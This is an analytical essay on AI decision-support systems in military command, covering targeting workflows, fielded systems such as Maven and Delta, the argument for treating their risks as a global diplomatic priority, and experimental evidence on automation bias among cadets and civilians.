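# AI decision support in military command: the case for global priority and the international means of reducing the risks

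## What AI decision-support systems do in a military command

An AI decision-support system is software that gives military decision-makers assessments, predictions, target nominations or recommended actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, find targets, estimate the harm an attack might do to civilians, and draft plans. Computer tools for this work date from the 1970s, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Machine learning has increased how much of the work the tools can do, and since about 2024 the tools have included language models.

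For years diplomats paid less attention to AI decision support than to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Decision support seemed safer because a person stays in charge. Critics argue that the software may largely shape the decisions that person approves. If they are right, the consequences range from breaches of international humanitarian law to escalation. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. The risks depend heavily on where in a command the software is used and what it does there.

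### From sensor to order

Command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders understand a situation, decide, give orders and learn the results. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, a spring 2026 essay from the Canadian peace-research group Project Ploughshares, compares it to an orchestra, in which the conductor sets the tempo and style and the musicians play the notes, sometimes with room to improvise. The comparison explains delegation well but leaves out the difficulty of getting information, since a commander mostly cannot see the battle the way a conductor can hear the orchestra.

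Drones, satellites, radars and radio intercepts produce raw data, which intelligence staff turn into a picture of who is where and doing what. Planners use the picture to draw up options, which armies call courses of action. The commander picks one and gives an order, units carry it out, and staff assess the result and use it to update the picture. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense published doctrine on attacks into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the effects. In practice the phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. AI decision support can help with all four, although Blanchard and Bruun think its use in setting goals is still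 mostly aspirational.

The most common job of these systems is data fusion, which means combining reports from different sensors into one display. A single analyst would take 85 years to look through one day's imagery from one commercial satellite company, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. It also quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying that before such software, staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

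In target nomination, which comes next, the software flags an object or a person as a possible target based on either of two kinds of evidence. An image model may recognize a vehicle in a drone video, and a second person can check this by watching the video. Or, as Blanchard and Bruun describe, a model may find that data on someone's movements and contacts resemble the data on known suspects. Nobody can verify by looking that the person belongs to an armed group, because membership has to be inferred.

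A collateral-damage estimate predicts the harm an attack would do to civilians and civilian objects nearby. AI might improve these estimates, for instance by mapping the water and power lines around a target. Other tools recommend which weapon to use, track a moving target, or compare images from before and after a strike to judge the damage.

### One strike from start to finish

How these functions fit together is clearest in an invented case from *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. The case is useful because nothing in it malfunctions.

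Intelligence analysts ask an AI decision-support system to find and rank targets in their area of operations. Its agents combine intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles at one site, and social-media posts by civilians who have noticed unusual military movement. By matching intercepts to images, the agents narrow the choice of targets before the analysts see any results. A site where the agents found no match may never appear on the screen, and analysts will find it much harder to question its omission than to question a target on the list.

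The system then presents the list in rank order, with a confidence level, sources and a collateral-damage estimate for each entry. The sources help because they let an analyst go back to the image or the intercept. But the ranking influences which entries get attention, because people short of time start at the top. The collateral-damage estimate also combines many assumptions into one output, such as who is likely to be in a building at a given hour.

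A targeting analyst selects a priority target and requests strike options. The system matches available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions and looks for the combination that poses the least risk to civilians and friendly forces. Protecting civilians and protecting friendly forces can conflict, so the software needs a rule for weighing one against the other, and the analyst may not know what that rule is. The system also returns only strike options, so watching the target for another day is considered only if a person thinks of it.

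New intelligence indicates that the target is preparing to move. This time the analyst narrows the choice by asking for new options that use only assets close enough to act at once. The system returns one revised course of action, with an updated collateral-damage estimate and a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius. An officer, a military lawyer and the authorizing commander weigh the risk that the target escapes against the greater danger to civilians.

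That is a serious decision, and they need the warning about the blast radius to make it. But it is a smaller decision than it looks, because the software's first pass has already determined, at least provisionally, whether the vehicles are military and whether the civilians' posts described these vehicles or others. The three people can reopen those questions, but the target is about to leave. The human judgment that matters in this debate is a person's own assessment of a decision, made with enough time, information, skill and authority to reject what the system recommends. The people in the memo's case have the authority, but it is unclear whether they have enough time.

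Human staffs have always narrowed what a commander sees, so narrowing is not objectionable in itself. An intelligence officer who briefs three targets has discarded thirty that the commander never hears about. One difference is that the commander can ask the officer why, and may know from experience which officers exaggerate. Another is that a model used across a whole force repeats the same omission everywhere, whereas individual officers would have left out different things.

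### How software drafts a plan

Choosing a weapon for one target is the simplest form of course-of-action generation. Planning for a battalion or a division is harder, and the makers of real systems publish little about how their systems do this. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) give a rare step-by-step account in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, though it describes a proposed design that nobody has fielded. Two of them work for South Korea's defense ministry and its defense research agency.

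The process starts with mission analysis. An operation order is a text with a fixed layout, so a language model can extract the tasks that higher headquarters assigned, their purpose, and further tasks that they imply. For example, an order to seize an objective may imply securing the road to it.

Meanwhile, other models build the picture of the enemy. They begin with a template of how the enemy arranges its forces under its doctrine, with command posts on high ground and artillery on the reverse slopes of hills. They fit the template to the terrain and add the units that observers have spotted. A generative model then estimates where the remaining units are. The resulting map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

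The software generates candidate plans from the mission and the map. It tests each plan in a simulated wargame against the enemy's most likely course of action, then compares the plans on probability of success, expected losses and reliability. It gives the commander a recommendation of the best plan and the reasons for it.

Park and colleagues warn that an inaccurate mission analysis greatly raises the chance of a flawed plan, and they call for the highest precision at that step. Two weaknesses in later steps deserve as much attention. First, a dashed line is a guess, but once it enters the wargame it can change the scores just as an observation would. Second, testing options against the most likely enemy plan favors those that do well when the enemy behaves as predicted. A plan that does slightly worse on average but holds up when the enemy does something unexpected and dangerous could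 rank second or be dropped. The commander would see a probability of success, but would have to know to ask which assumptions it depended on.

### Decision trees, image classifiers and agents

The term "AI" covers several generations of tools, which armies use side by side, often within one product. Wood and colleagues would like to drop the word from the debate because a criticism that is fair to one kind of system may not apply to another at all.

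The oldest kind of decision-support system follows rules that people wrote. Early systems relied on elaborate decision trees, to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. Staff can trace a conclusion back to the rule that produced it, but a rule-based system works poorly in situations that the rule writers did not foresee.

Developers train image classifiers on large numbers of labeled pictures, and the classifiers then mark similar objects in new footage. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to do this with drone video that nobody had time to watch. A classifier can be badly wrong, especially in terrain unlike its training data, and nobody can read its reasons the way they could read a rule. But its output is only a box and a label on a picture, so a person can look at the same picture and disagree.

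Large language models take in documents, intercepts and the detections of other models, answer questions in ordinary language, and propose what to do. In 2023 Palantir, the US company that builds Maven's main software, published a demonstration of planned capabilities in which an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and gets back courses of action. CSIS, citing unpublished Palantir documents, reports that by 2026 Maven had an "Agent Studio" that supplies interactive assistants with an organization's own information and tools. A Palantir post of March 2026 describes an agent that receives detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps.

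Such agents make possible what may be called autonomous decision support, which chooses and carries out several steps of analysis or planning without a person checking each one. The system in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example works this way when it fuses its sources. An agent's work is much harder to check than a classifier's, where the user only has to check a label. An analyst would have to reconstruct which sources the agent searched, which it skipped and what it dropped from its summary, and doing all that would leave little time saved.

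Progress is uneven between countries. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the Russian military rates its image and signal processing at levels 6 to 9 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, and its language processing at 1 to 3. Russian developers make up for the weakness in language processing by adapting openly available foreign models, including Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA.

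### What armed forces are reported to use

The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System, which came out of the Pentagon's wider Project Maven and has Palantir as its prime software integrator. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that yellow boxes on the system's map mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes a weapon for each target. In the same program, the user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch its effects. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer moves a detection into the targeting process with a few mouse clicks.

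The gains in speed are large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the war that followed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that supplied Maven's image models, put the system's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The two figures come from different settings, but if 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation and no time for anything else. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor, but the performance figures in its account cover only speed and staffing, not how often a nomination is right.

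Maven's language-model functions have run on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give blanket permission for "any lawful use" of Claude, and the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove the model from their defense products. Palantir says its software can work with different models, so the model that interprets the intelligence may change while the interface stays the same.

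Whitworth also said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with "no human hands" involved in producing or distributing it, according to a Tom's Hardware report that SoylentNews reposted. The plan concerned intelligence reports, not strikes, but under it commanders would receive documents that no analyst had read.

The Maven Smart System has spread fast. NATO has its own version, which its Joint Warfare Centre calls the alliance's first AI-enabled command-and-control system for warfighting (*The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, 2025). In the United States, the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, an increase that a Pentagon official linked to the war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Adamowski reported on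 November 30 that Poland had signed a contract for the system (*Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026).

Ukraine's counterpart, Delta, grew from the work of volunteers who began flying reconnaissance drones after 2014 and found that their information reached the artillery too slowly. It puts drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on a shared map. Its functions also include AI target detection and distributing tasks between units, and it has about 250,000 users, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«دلتا»... «العين الرقمية» لأوكرانيا في حربها التكنولوجية مع روسيا*, which relays a *Le Monde* investigation.

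In the underground command post described in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine*, software finds targets and shares their locations, but people still handle nearly all the other steps. Colored frames on the live drone video mark Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and cases where the two are hard to tell apart in orange. When a red frame marks a running Russian soldier, a duty officer types in the coordinates, and a diamond appears on the map of every nearby unit. Within minutes three attack drones are in the air. The first one misses, and the officer passes the location and the video to other drone teams. Ukraine also uses Palantir's products to analyze intelligence and plan operations, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Germany is set to become the first NATO country to adopt Delta, though without access to Ukraine's combat data, as Mukhina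 (2026) reports in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*.

Russia's defense minister announced a system called Svod in August 2025, with field trials to follow that autumn. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, a Ukrainian report based on a *Forbes* article of January 2026, describes it as a decision-support tool for tactical commanders that is still on its way to deployment. Svod draws on satellites and aerial reconnaissance, among other sources. CSIS is unsure whether it is new or a reworking of earlier projects, one of which suffered from unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming. Russia has had more success with a simpler tool, the Glaz/Groza software, which turns drone footage into targeting data for artillery and has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes.

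Evidence on China is the weakest because its military programs are secret. Researchers at its National University of Defense Technology have tested a language-model "digital chief of staff" in a simulated amphibious landing, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian report that relays the *South China Morning Post*. The system's main job is to identify the information a commander most needs but lacks. As armored units moved inland in the simulation, it flagged the lack of information on the enemy's reserves and recommended sending reconnaissance. The researchers compared it with five experienced officers and reported that its decisions were 43 percent faster. The army has reportedly introduced the system at battalion level. A test with five officers and one scenario is weak evidence of how the system would perform in combat,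 and it works poorly for a commander with no record of past decisions to learn from.

Chinese military sources differ on how much AI should decide. The armed forces' official newspaper says that machines may draft options but commanders must decide. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 articles asserting this in 2018 and 153 in 2025. But in August 2026 a major general who heads an army engineering university proposed that algorithms produce optimal plans and that AI automate decisions in real time, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*. Neither statement is evidence of what Chinese units have in the field.

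### Where decision support ends

The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons matters in practice because different rules apply. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, for example, does not cover decision support. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by who decides to attack a particular target. People who use an autonomous weapon decide beforehand in general terms, for instance on a type of target, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever it encounters. With decision support, a person interprets the output and decides about the specific target. A false identification by an autonomous weapon therefore leads to an attack unless something stops it, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if someone accepts it and acts on it.

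A weapon does not need AI to count as autonomous, and some classifications include landmines. The American Patriot air-defense missile system can count as autonomous in "auto-fire" mode, when it engages targets by itself, but not in manual mode, when an operator decides whether to engage the target it has selected. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category depends as much on how a force configures and commands a system as on the machine. That seems right, and it makes some systems hard to classify.

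Suppose software nominates 200 targets and a commander approves the whole list with one signature. If other people later examine each target before ordering a strike, this is ordinary decision support with a careless first stage. If nobody does, the signature works much like the general instruction given to an autonomous weapon. The system still meets the formal definition of decision support, because a person approved the targets and people launch the attacks, even though nobody judged the targets individually.

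A recommendation that takes effect unless somebody vetoes it is easier to classify. A weapon is autonomous if it needs no human input in order to act, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A system that fires when the time for a veto runs out is therefore an autonomous weapon, whatever its maker calls it. A system that reroutes a supply convoy under the same arrangement is plain automation, because its recommendation does not lead to the use of force.

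Some existing decision-support software comes close to being an autonomous weapon system. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with the company in May 2026 that parts of the platform behind Maven can run automatically to the point where a person approves a target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval by tapping a phone or tablet. Without that approval, the same software and weapons would be an autonomous weapon system. The classification therefore depends entirely on what the soldier knows when giving it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect that decision.

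An agent that sends out drones to gather more data applies no force, so it is not a weapon. If it picks the routes and subjects itself, it is a clear example of autonomous decision support. But it is not passive, because its drones may cross a border or look to the other side like preparation for an attack. The agent that proposed a target would also be choosing where to look for confirmation, so an analyst who later sees a confidence level of 90 percent would need to know whether the drones searched anywhere they could have found evidence against the target.

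## The argument for treating the risks as a global priority

Calling a risk a global priority means claiming that it deserves a share of the limited time and political effort that governments spend on diplomacy. The strength of the claim depends on how much harm the risk could do, how far the harm would spread across borders, how neglected the risk is, and whether joint action could reduce it. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons met for only ten days in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Small delegations often send the same few diplomats to every disarmament meeting, so giving time to a new subject partly means taking it from existing ones.

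A problem can be important without being a global priority. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, but a government can make its own roads safer without its neighbors' consent. Treating the risks of decision support as a global priority also does not imply banning it. Someone who wants urgent talks on the technology may still want armies to use it, for instance because they accept the claim that AI makes strikes more precise.

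### Six premises

The argument for priority has six premises:

1. A person's approval of a recommendation does not by itself mean that the person judged it.
2. Errors in these systems can harm civilians on a large scale.
3. The systems can speed up or worsen a crisis between states.
4. In the worst case, such a crisis ends in the use of nuclear weapons.
5. Existing law and national rules leave gaps.
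6. International action could reduce the risk.

If they hold, governments should give the subject more diplomatic attention than it gets now, ahead of at least some of its competitors.

The argument depends on the premise about human approval. If the officers who approve recommendations had the time and information to judge each one, a bad recommendation would usually do no more damage than a bad briefing, and armies could address the problem through training. The argument also needs the premises about gaps and about international action. Diplomats would have little to add if existing rules were already adequate, and no reason to try if no agreement they could reach would make a difference. A gap can be either a missing rule or a rule that nobody is sure how to apply to this kind of software.

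Either harm to civilians or harm to relations between states is enough to support the argument. Harm to civilians makes the weaker case for global priority, because most of the damage falls within one war. It still concerns other governments, since they are bound by the same law and increasingly buy the same software. A crisis between states concerns everyone more directly, because it can draw in countries that had no part in the original misjudgment.

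The case for global priority is stronger if AI decision support could contribute to nuclear war, because harm on that scale deserves attention even at a low probability. Without the nuclear premise, the possible harm is smaller but still serious. However, the nuclear premise alone supports concern about only a small number of systems in nine countries, and safeguards for those systems might not reduce the risks of using AI to select conventional targets.

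The argument depends on four premises: people approve the systems' recommendations without exercising judgment, serious harm of one kind or the other results, existing rules leave gaps, and international action can help. A reader who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about 41 percent. A reader can therefore find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Even so, 41 percent may be enough, since governments prepare for many less likely dangers.

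### Who makes the case

Garcia (2026) gives the fullest statement of the argument in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Global Challenges Foundation's survey of what it considers the greatest threats to humanity's future. Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, argues that systems trained on data can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. Garcia also argues that these systems shorten the time for decisions, so leaders in a crisis between nuclear-armed states might authorize a response before they understand what is happening. The short chapter touches on all six premises but mostly asserts them. Garcia calls machine learning "inherently unreliable" without giving error rates or comparing the software with the human staffs it assists, and does not rank this risk against the others in the report.

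Garcia also argues that time is running out for effective governance as armed forces build the systems into their institutions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same argument about procurement commitments. The rapid spread of the Maven Smart System supports this argument. However, software is easier to change than aircraft, and an update could add a warning or a delay to every terminal. Staffing cuts are probably harder to reverse, because a force that has replaced its analysts with software cannot quickly go back to checking targets by hand.

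António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, makes a broader and more cautious case. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), he recommended that states move toward a dedicated process on military AI. That September he told the Security Council that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm," as quoted in *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, an article from the UN's regional information center (UNRIC). Guterres is concerned with military AI as a whole, including its possible use in making chemical and biological weapons, and he supports giving priority to decision support only as part of that.

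Rosen and Anderson-Samways single out decision support as a neglected source of risk. They attribute the limited scrutiny to a mistaken belief that such systems preserve human judgment. Their memo supports the premise about approval and, for one country, the premise about gaps. It does not address international action, since all four of its recommendations concern US policy. If the Pentagon could solve the problem by rewriting its own directive, international action would be unnecessary. An advocate of global priority therefore has to explain why governments would not act alone, and the usual explanation is that they fear falling behind their rivals.

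These advocates are not entirely independent of one another. Garcia is a member of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain and, according to the web version of Garcia's chapter *AI in military decision-making*, an adviser to the foundation that published it. The commission sent its views to Guterres for his 2025 report. According to *Responsible by Design*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, the commission later recommended a permanent multilateral dialogue much like the process he had proposed. The advocates' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the conclusion separately.

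### How neglected the risk is

None of the six premises concerns how much attention the subject already gets. Until recently, multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with autonomous weapons, a field that *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls "important yet narrow." When the UN secretary-general asked states for their views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 replied. When he asked about other military uses of AI in 2025, 31 replied by the deadline, about eight weeks after the request.

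Bruun and colleagues think the low number of replies reflects states' greater capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least their more developed positions on them, rather than indifference. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* similarly warns that many states lack the resources or expertise to participate meaningfully. The replies fit that explanation. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states answered, including China, Russia and Israel, but Egypt was the only African state that did. The United States, which has the best-documented system, did not answer.

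Votes suggest much more interest. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI with 167 votes in favour and 5 against, slightly more support than the 164 votes for that month's resolution on autonomous weapons. But voting for a resolution commits a state to little, and this one led to only three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Autonomous weapons had twelve days of talks in 2025 alone, including two days of consultations in New York. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five states that voted against the military AI resolution, which weakens the premise that international action could help.

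Governments have also discussed the subject outside the UN, mainly at REAIM, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that began in The Hague in 2023. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) reports that more than 60 states endorsed the outcome of the 2024 summit, but only 39 endorsed the outcome of the 2026 summit. Interest may not have faded, because the 2026 text was more specific and therefore harder to sign.

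Military AI is most clearly left out of international scientific assessment. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts to publish a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, together with an annual Global Dialogue on governing it. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to the non-military domain. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a draft approved in November 2026 also concerned non-military uses. States may have had good reasons to exclude military uses, since secrecy would hamper any panel on military systems and including the subject might have prevented any agreement. Still, diplomats cannot turn to the panel to find out how often target nominations are wrong.

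Decision support gets less attention than these figures suggest, because diplomats usually treat it as one item within military AI, alongside logistics and cyber defense. Bruun and colleagues list 11 priorities for future dialogue that states named in their replies, and only one specifically concerns systems that directly support combat operations. The risk is neglected compared with autonomous weapons, and probably also given how fast armies are adopting the systems. But governments no longer ignore it, and it is less neglected now than it was in 2023.

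### Whether other weapons should come first

There is a good case for addressing autonomous weapons first, because no person checks for a false identification before they attack. The talks on them were also further along. The expert group works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose member states decide by consensus, and under its mandate it had until the end of 2026 to agree on the elements of an instrument. Adding decision support to its agenda could have distracted it from that work.

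Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) replies that worse human judgment is the greater danger. It cites research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can lose the ability to do it themselves, and finds little evidence that the Pentagon is guarding against this. This is concerning, but it does not show which danger is greater. The present scale of use is a better reply. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

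Governments also have a practical reason not to wait. If they restricted only autonomous weapons, a force could avoid the restrictions by having an officer approve each list of targets without reading it. An agreement on autonomous weapons would therefore depend on some standard for human judgment in decision support. This is a good argument for taking up the two subjects together, but not for putting decision support ahead of autonomous weapons.

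Nuclear arms have a stronger claim to priority on scale than conventional targeting tools, because no failure of such a tool could by itself kill as many people as a nuclear war. Nuclear arms control is also in trouble. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus. Guterres holds that nuclear risks will last as long as the weapons do.

But nuclear arms already receive considerable attention. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that 150 states backed the latest in a series of abolition resolutions now in its 33rd year. Another day of talks on abolition may well achieve less than a day on decision support, on which many states have yet to form a position. The subjects also overlap, since AI in warning and command systems is a nuclear risk. If governments could pursue only one of them, it should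 be nuclear arms. But they can pursue several, so decision support can still deserve priority even though it should not come first.

### Whether the category is too broad to rank

Another objection is that nobody can sensibly rank "AI" as a priority, because the word covers systems with little in common. Wood and colleagues wrote in a February 2026 preprint that nobody should ever discuss or try to regulate AI as such. Their examples are persuasive. Clearview's facial recognition raises worries about bias and false matches, while Primer's software, which summarizes intercepted Russian speech in English, could mistake a harmless local expression for a suspicious one. A safeguard against one of these errors would do little to prevent the other.

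In the version published in May, Wood and colleagues softened the claim and accepted that law and governance may need an umbrella term to set the scope of a rule. But they added that even "AI decision-support system" needs more detail in nearly all cases, and they offered policy writers a template for describing the type of system, what it can do, at what step in the work people use it, and how they control it.

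Under the template, the argument for priority might cover machine-learning systems, including language models, that combine intelligence, nominate targets or recommend actions before a decision on force, where a person approves the result without checking the steps behind it. This category is narrow enough to rank, and it excludes office software and tools that predict when an aircraft needs maintenance.

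The narrower description also reveals that different systems support different premises, which weakens the argument. Tools used in targeting cells might misidentify civilians, tools used to advise senior commanders might worsen a crisis, and tools that process warnings of an attack might contribute to nuclear use. An advocate who groups these harms under one name can make several modest risks look like one large one. The best reason for grouping them is that in each case a person may approve something they had no real chance to check. If similar safeguards would work in a targeting cell and a warning center, diplomats can reasonably treat the uses as one subject. If not, they should give priority to the use with the strongest evidence of serious harm.

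### Whether hype explains the urgency

Some of the urgency to adopt military AI is artificial. Just Security describes how marketing and governments' public boasts about adoption have created a fear of falling behind, and how a panel at the 2026 REAIM summit recommended faster military procurement. A skeptic of making the risks a global priority could argue that if the systems do less than their makers advertise, the dangers may be exaggerated too.

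Just Security draws a different conclusion. It criticizes a false urgency to buy, and procurement is slow partly because armies need time to establish that a system is fit and safe. A tool that performs worse than advertised is more dangerous if its users believe the advertising. The article therefore supports the summit's recommendations on testing. Its wider claim that AI has yet to perform as promised is less convincing, at least for speed, given Maven's results in the Army's exercises.

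The charge of hype is fair for some forecasts. Garcia writes that wars might be decided at "algorithmic speed" with humans reduced to observers, but the chapter gives no way to tell how likely that is. The case for priority is easier to defend when it is based on systems that armies already use.

Markets correct some hype, because a company that loses money on a bad product stops buying it. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, points out that military AI differs from business software because its harms fall on people other than the buyer and secrecy is the default. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that US technology companies are gaining influence over how the government tests and oversees the products they sell. Secrecy makes it hard to obtain error rates that would show whether the danger is large or small, so it hinders skeptics as well.

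## Whether human approval amounts to human judgment

A commander who approves a target may have weighed the evidence or only glanced at a confidence score, and the log records the same approval either way. Finding out whether people in the loop exercise judgment therefore requires studying their behavior, which researchers have begun to do in experiments. They look for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favor of one's own opinion even when the machine is more likely to be right.

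### Experiments with cadets and civilians

The most direct military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets used the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten more aircraft with some features partly or fully hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each one. They gave an answer, received a recommendation in most rounds, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

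The comparison group was 702 university-educated civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those figures understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in 8.3 percent of those trials and the civilians in 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

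The cadets did better, but it is hard to say why. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. But a person's AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether the person was a cadet or a civilian. The civilians also got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, close to chance, while the cadets got 77 percent, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores, so guessing cannot fully explain it, but the cadets may just have tried harder. A better sign of judgment is that the cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians treated the two almost alike.

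Kahn and colleagues also probably overstate how often people rejected correct AI advice. They report a rate of about 45 percent of trials in both groups, which would suggest that armies should worry more about distrust than about excessive trust. But they seem to count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, including people who had been right from the start. Their analysis covers 516 trials for the cadets, about as many as one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, whether or not the advice differed from the cadet's initial answer.

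Nor are cadets typical soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now."

The idea that knowledge of AI protects people comes from the larger survey that supplied the civilians, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). It gave the airplane task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The researchers expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to fall in between. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, 25 percent in the middle of the range, and 16 percent for those with the most.

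The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because three-quarters of the respondents scored in roughly the bottom third of the scale and the estimate for experts therefore depends on few people. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, since much of the advice was right and people should have taken it. But if the curve is real, an army that gives its analysts a short introduction to AI might make them more likely to trust it too readily.

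Neither experiment tested serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite studies of US cadets and military personnel by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow. Respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used and overseen. These findings describe attitudes, and an officer who holds them might still accept a wrong recommendation when tired.

### What a survey cannot show about combat

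In both experiments, people answered first and got advice afterward. In a targeting cell, the analyst usually sees the software's nominations, often ranked, before forming a view. This creates a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or option one sees. An analyst may take the top entry as the standard and ask only whether anything lower down beats it. Wood and colleagues warn that the way decision support frames a choice can undermine careful weighing, but they offer no experiment of their own. The airplane task could not detect anchoring because participants had already committed to an answer.

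The task also tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. A collateral-damage estimate that leaves out a clinic could cause this kind of error, and the officer approving the strike would have no recommendation to disagree with.

The advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, and the cadets typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, whereas a system in the field might be right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making the software more reliable may therefore make reviewers worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

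Survey participants do not face fear, exhaustion or a superior who wants an answer, all of which would probably raise the error rates. High stakes can also have the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew warier of algorithms as decisions became more serious. The experiments show that people sometimes abandon a correct answer when a machine recommends a different one, and that some groups do so more than others, but they do not show how often this would happen in war.

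### Five conditions of judgment

To exercise judgment when approving a recommendation, a person needs time, independent information, skill, authority and the ability to refuse without fear of punishment. The approval log may not show when any of these conditions is missing.

Lack of time is the most familiar reason that human approval falls short of judgment, but people can also fail to exercise judgment when they have time. The UK Post Office did not have to decide in seconds, yet it wrongly prosecuted 736 of its branch operators for embezzlement because it believed a faulty accounting system (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

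A reviewer who can consult only what the system has already processed does not have independent information. For example, if an analyst checks an agent's summary of an intercept against the agent's own translation, and the translation is wrong, the summary will match the translation and the check will miss the error.

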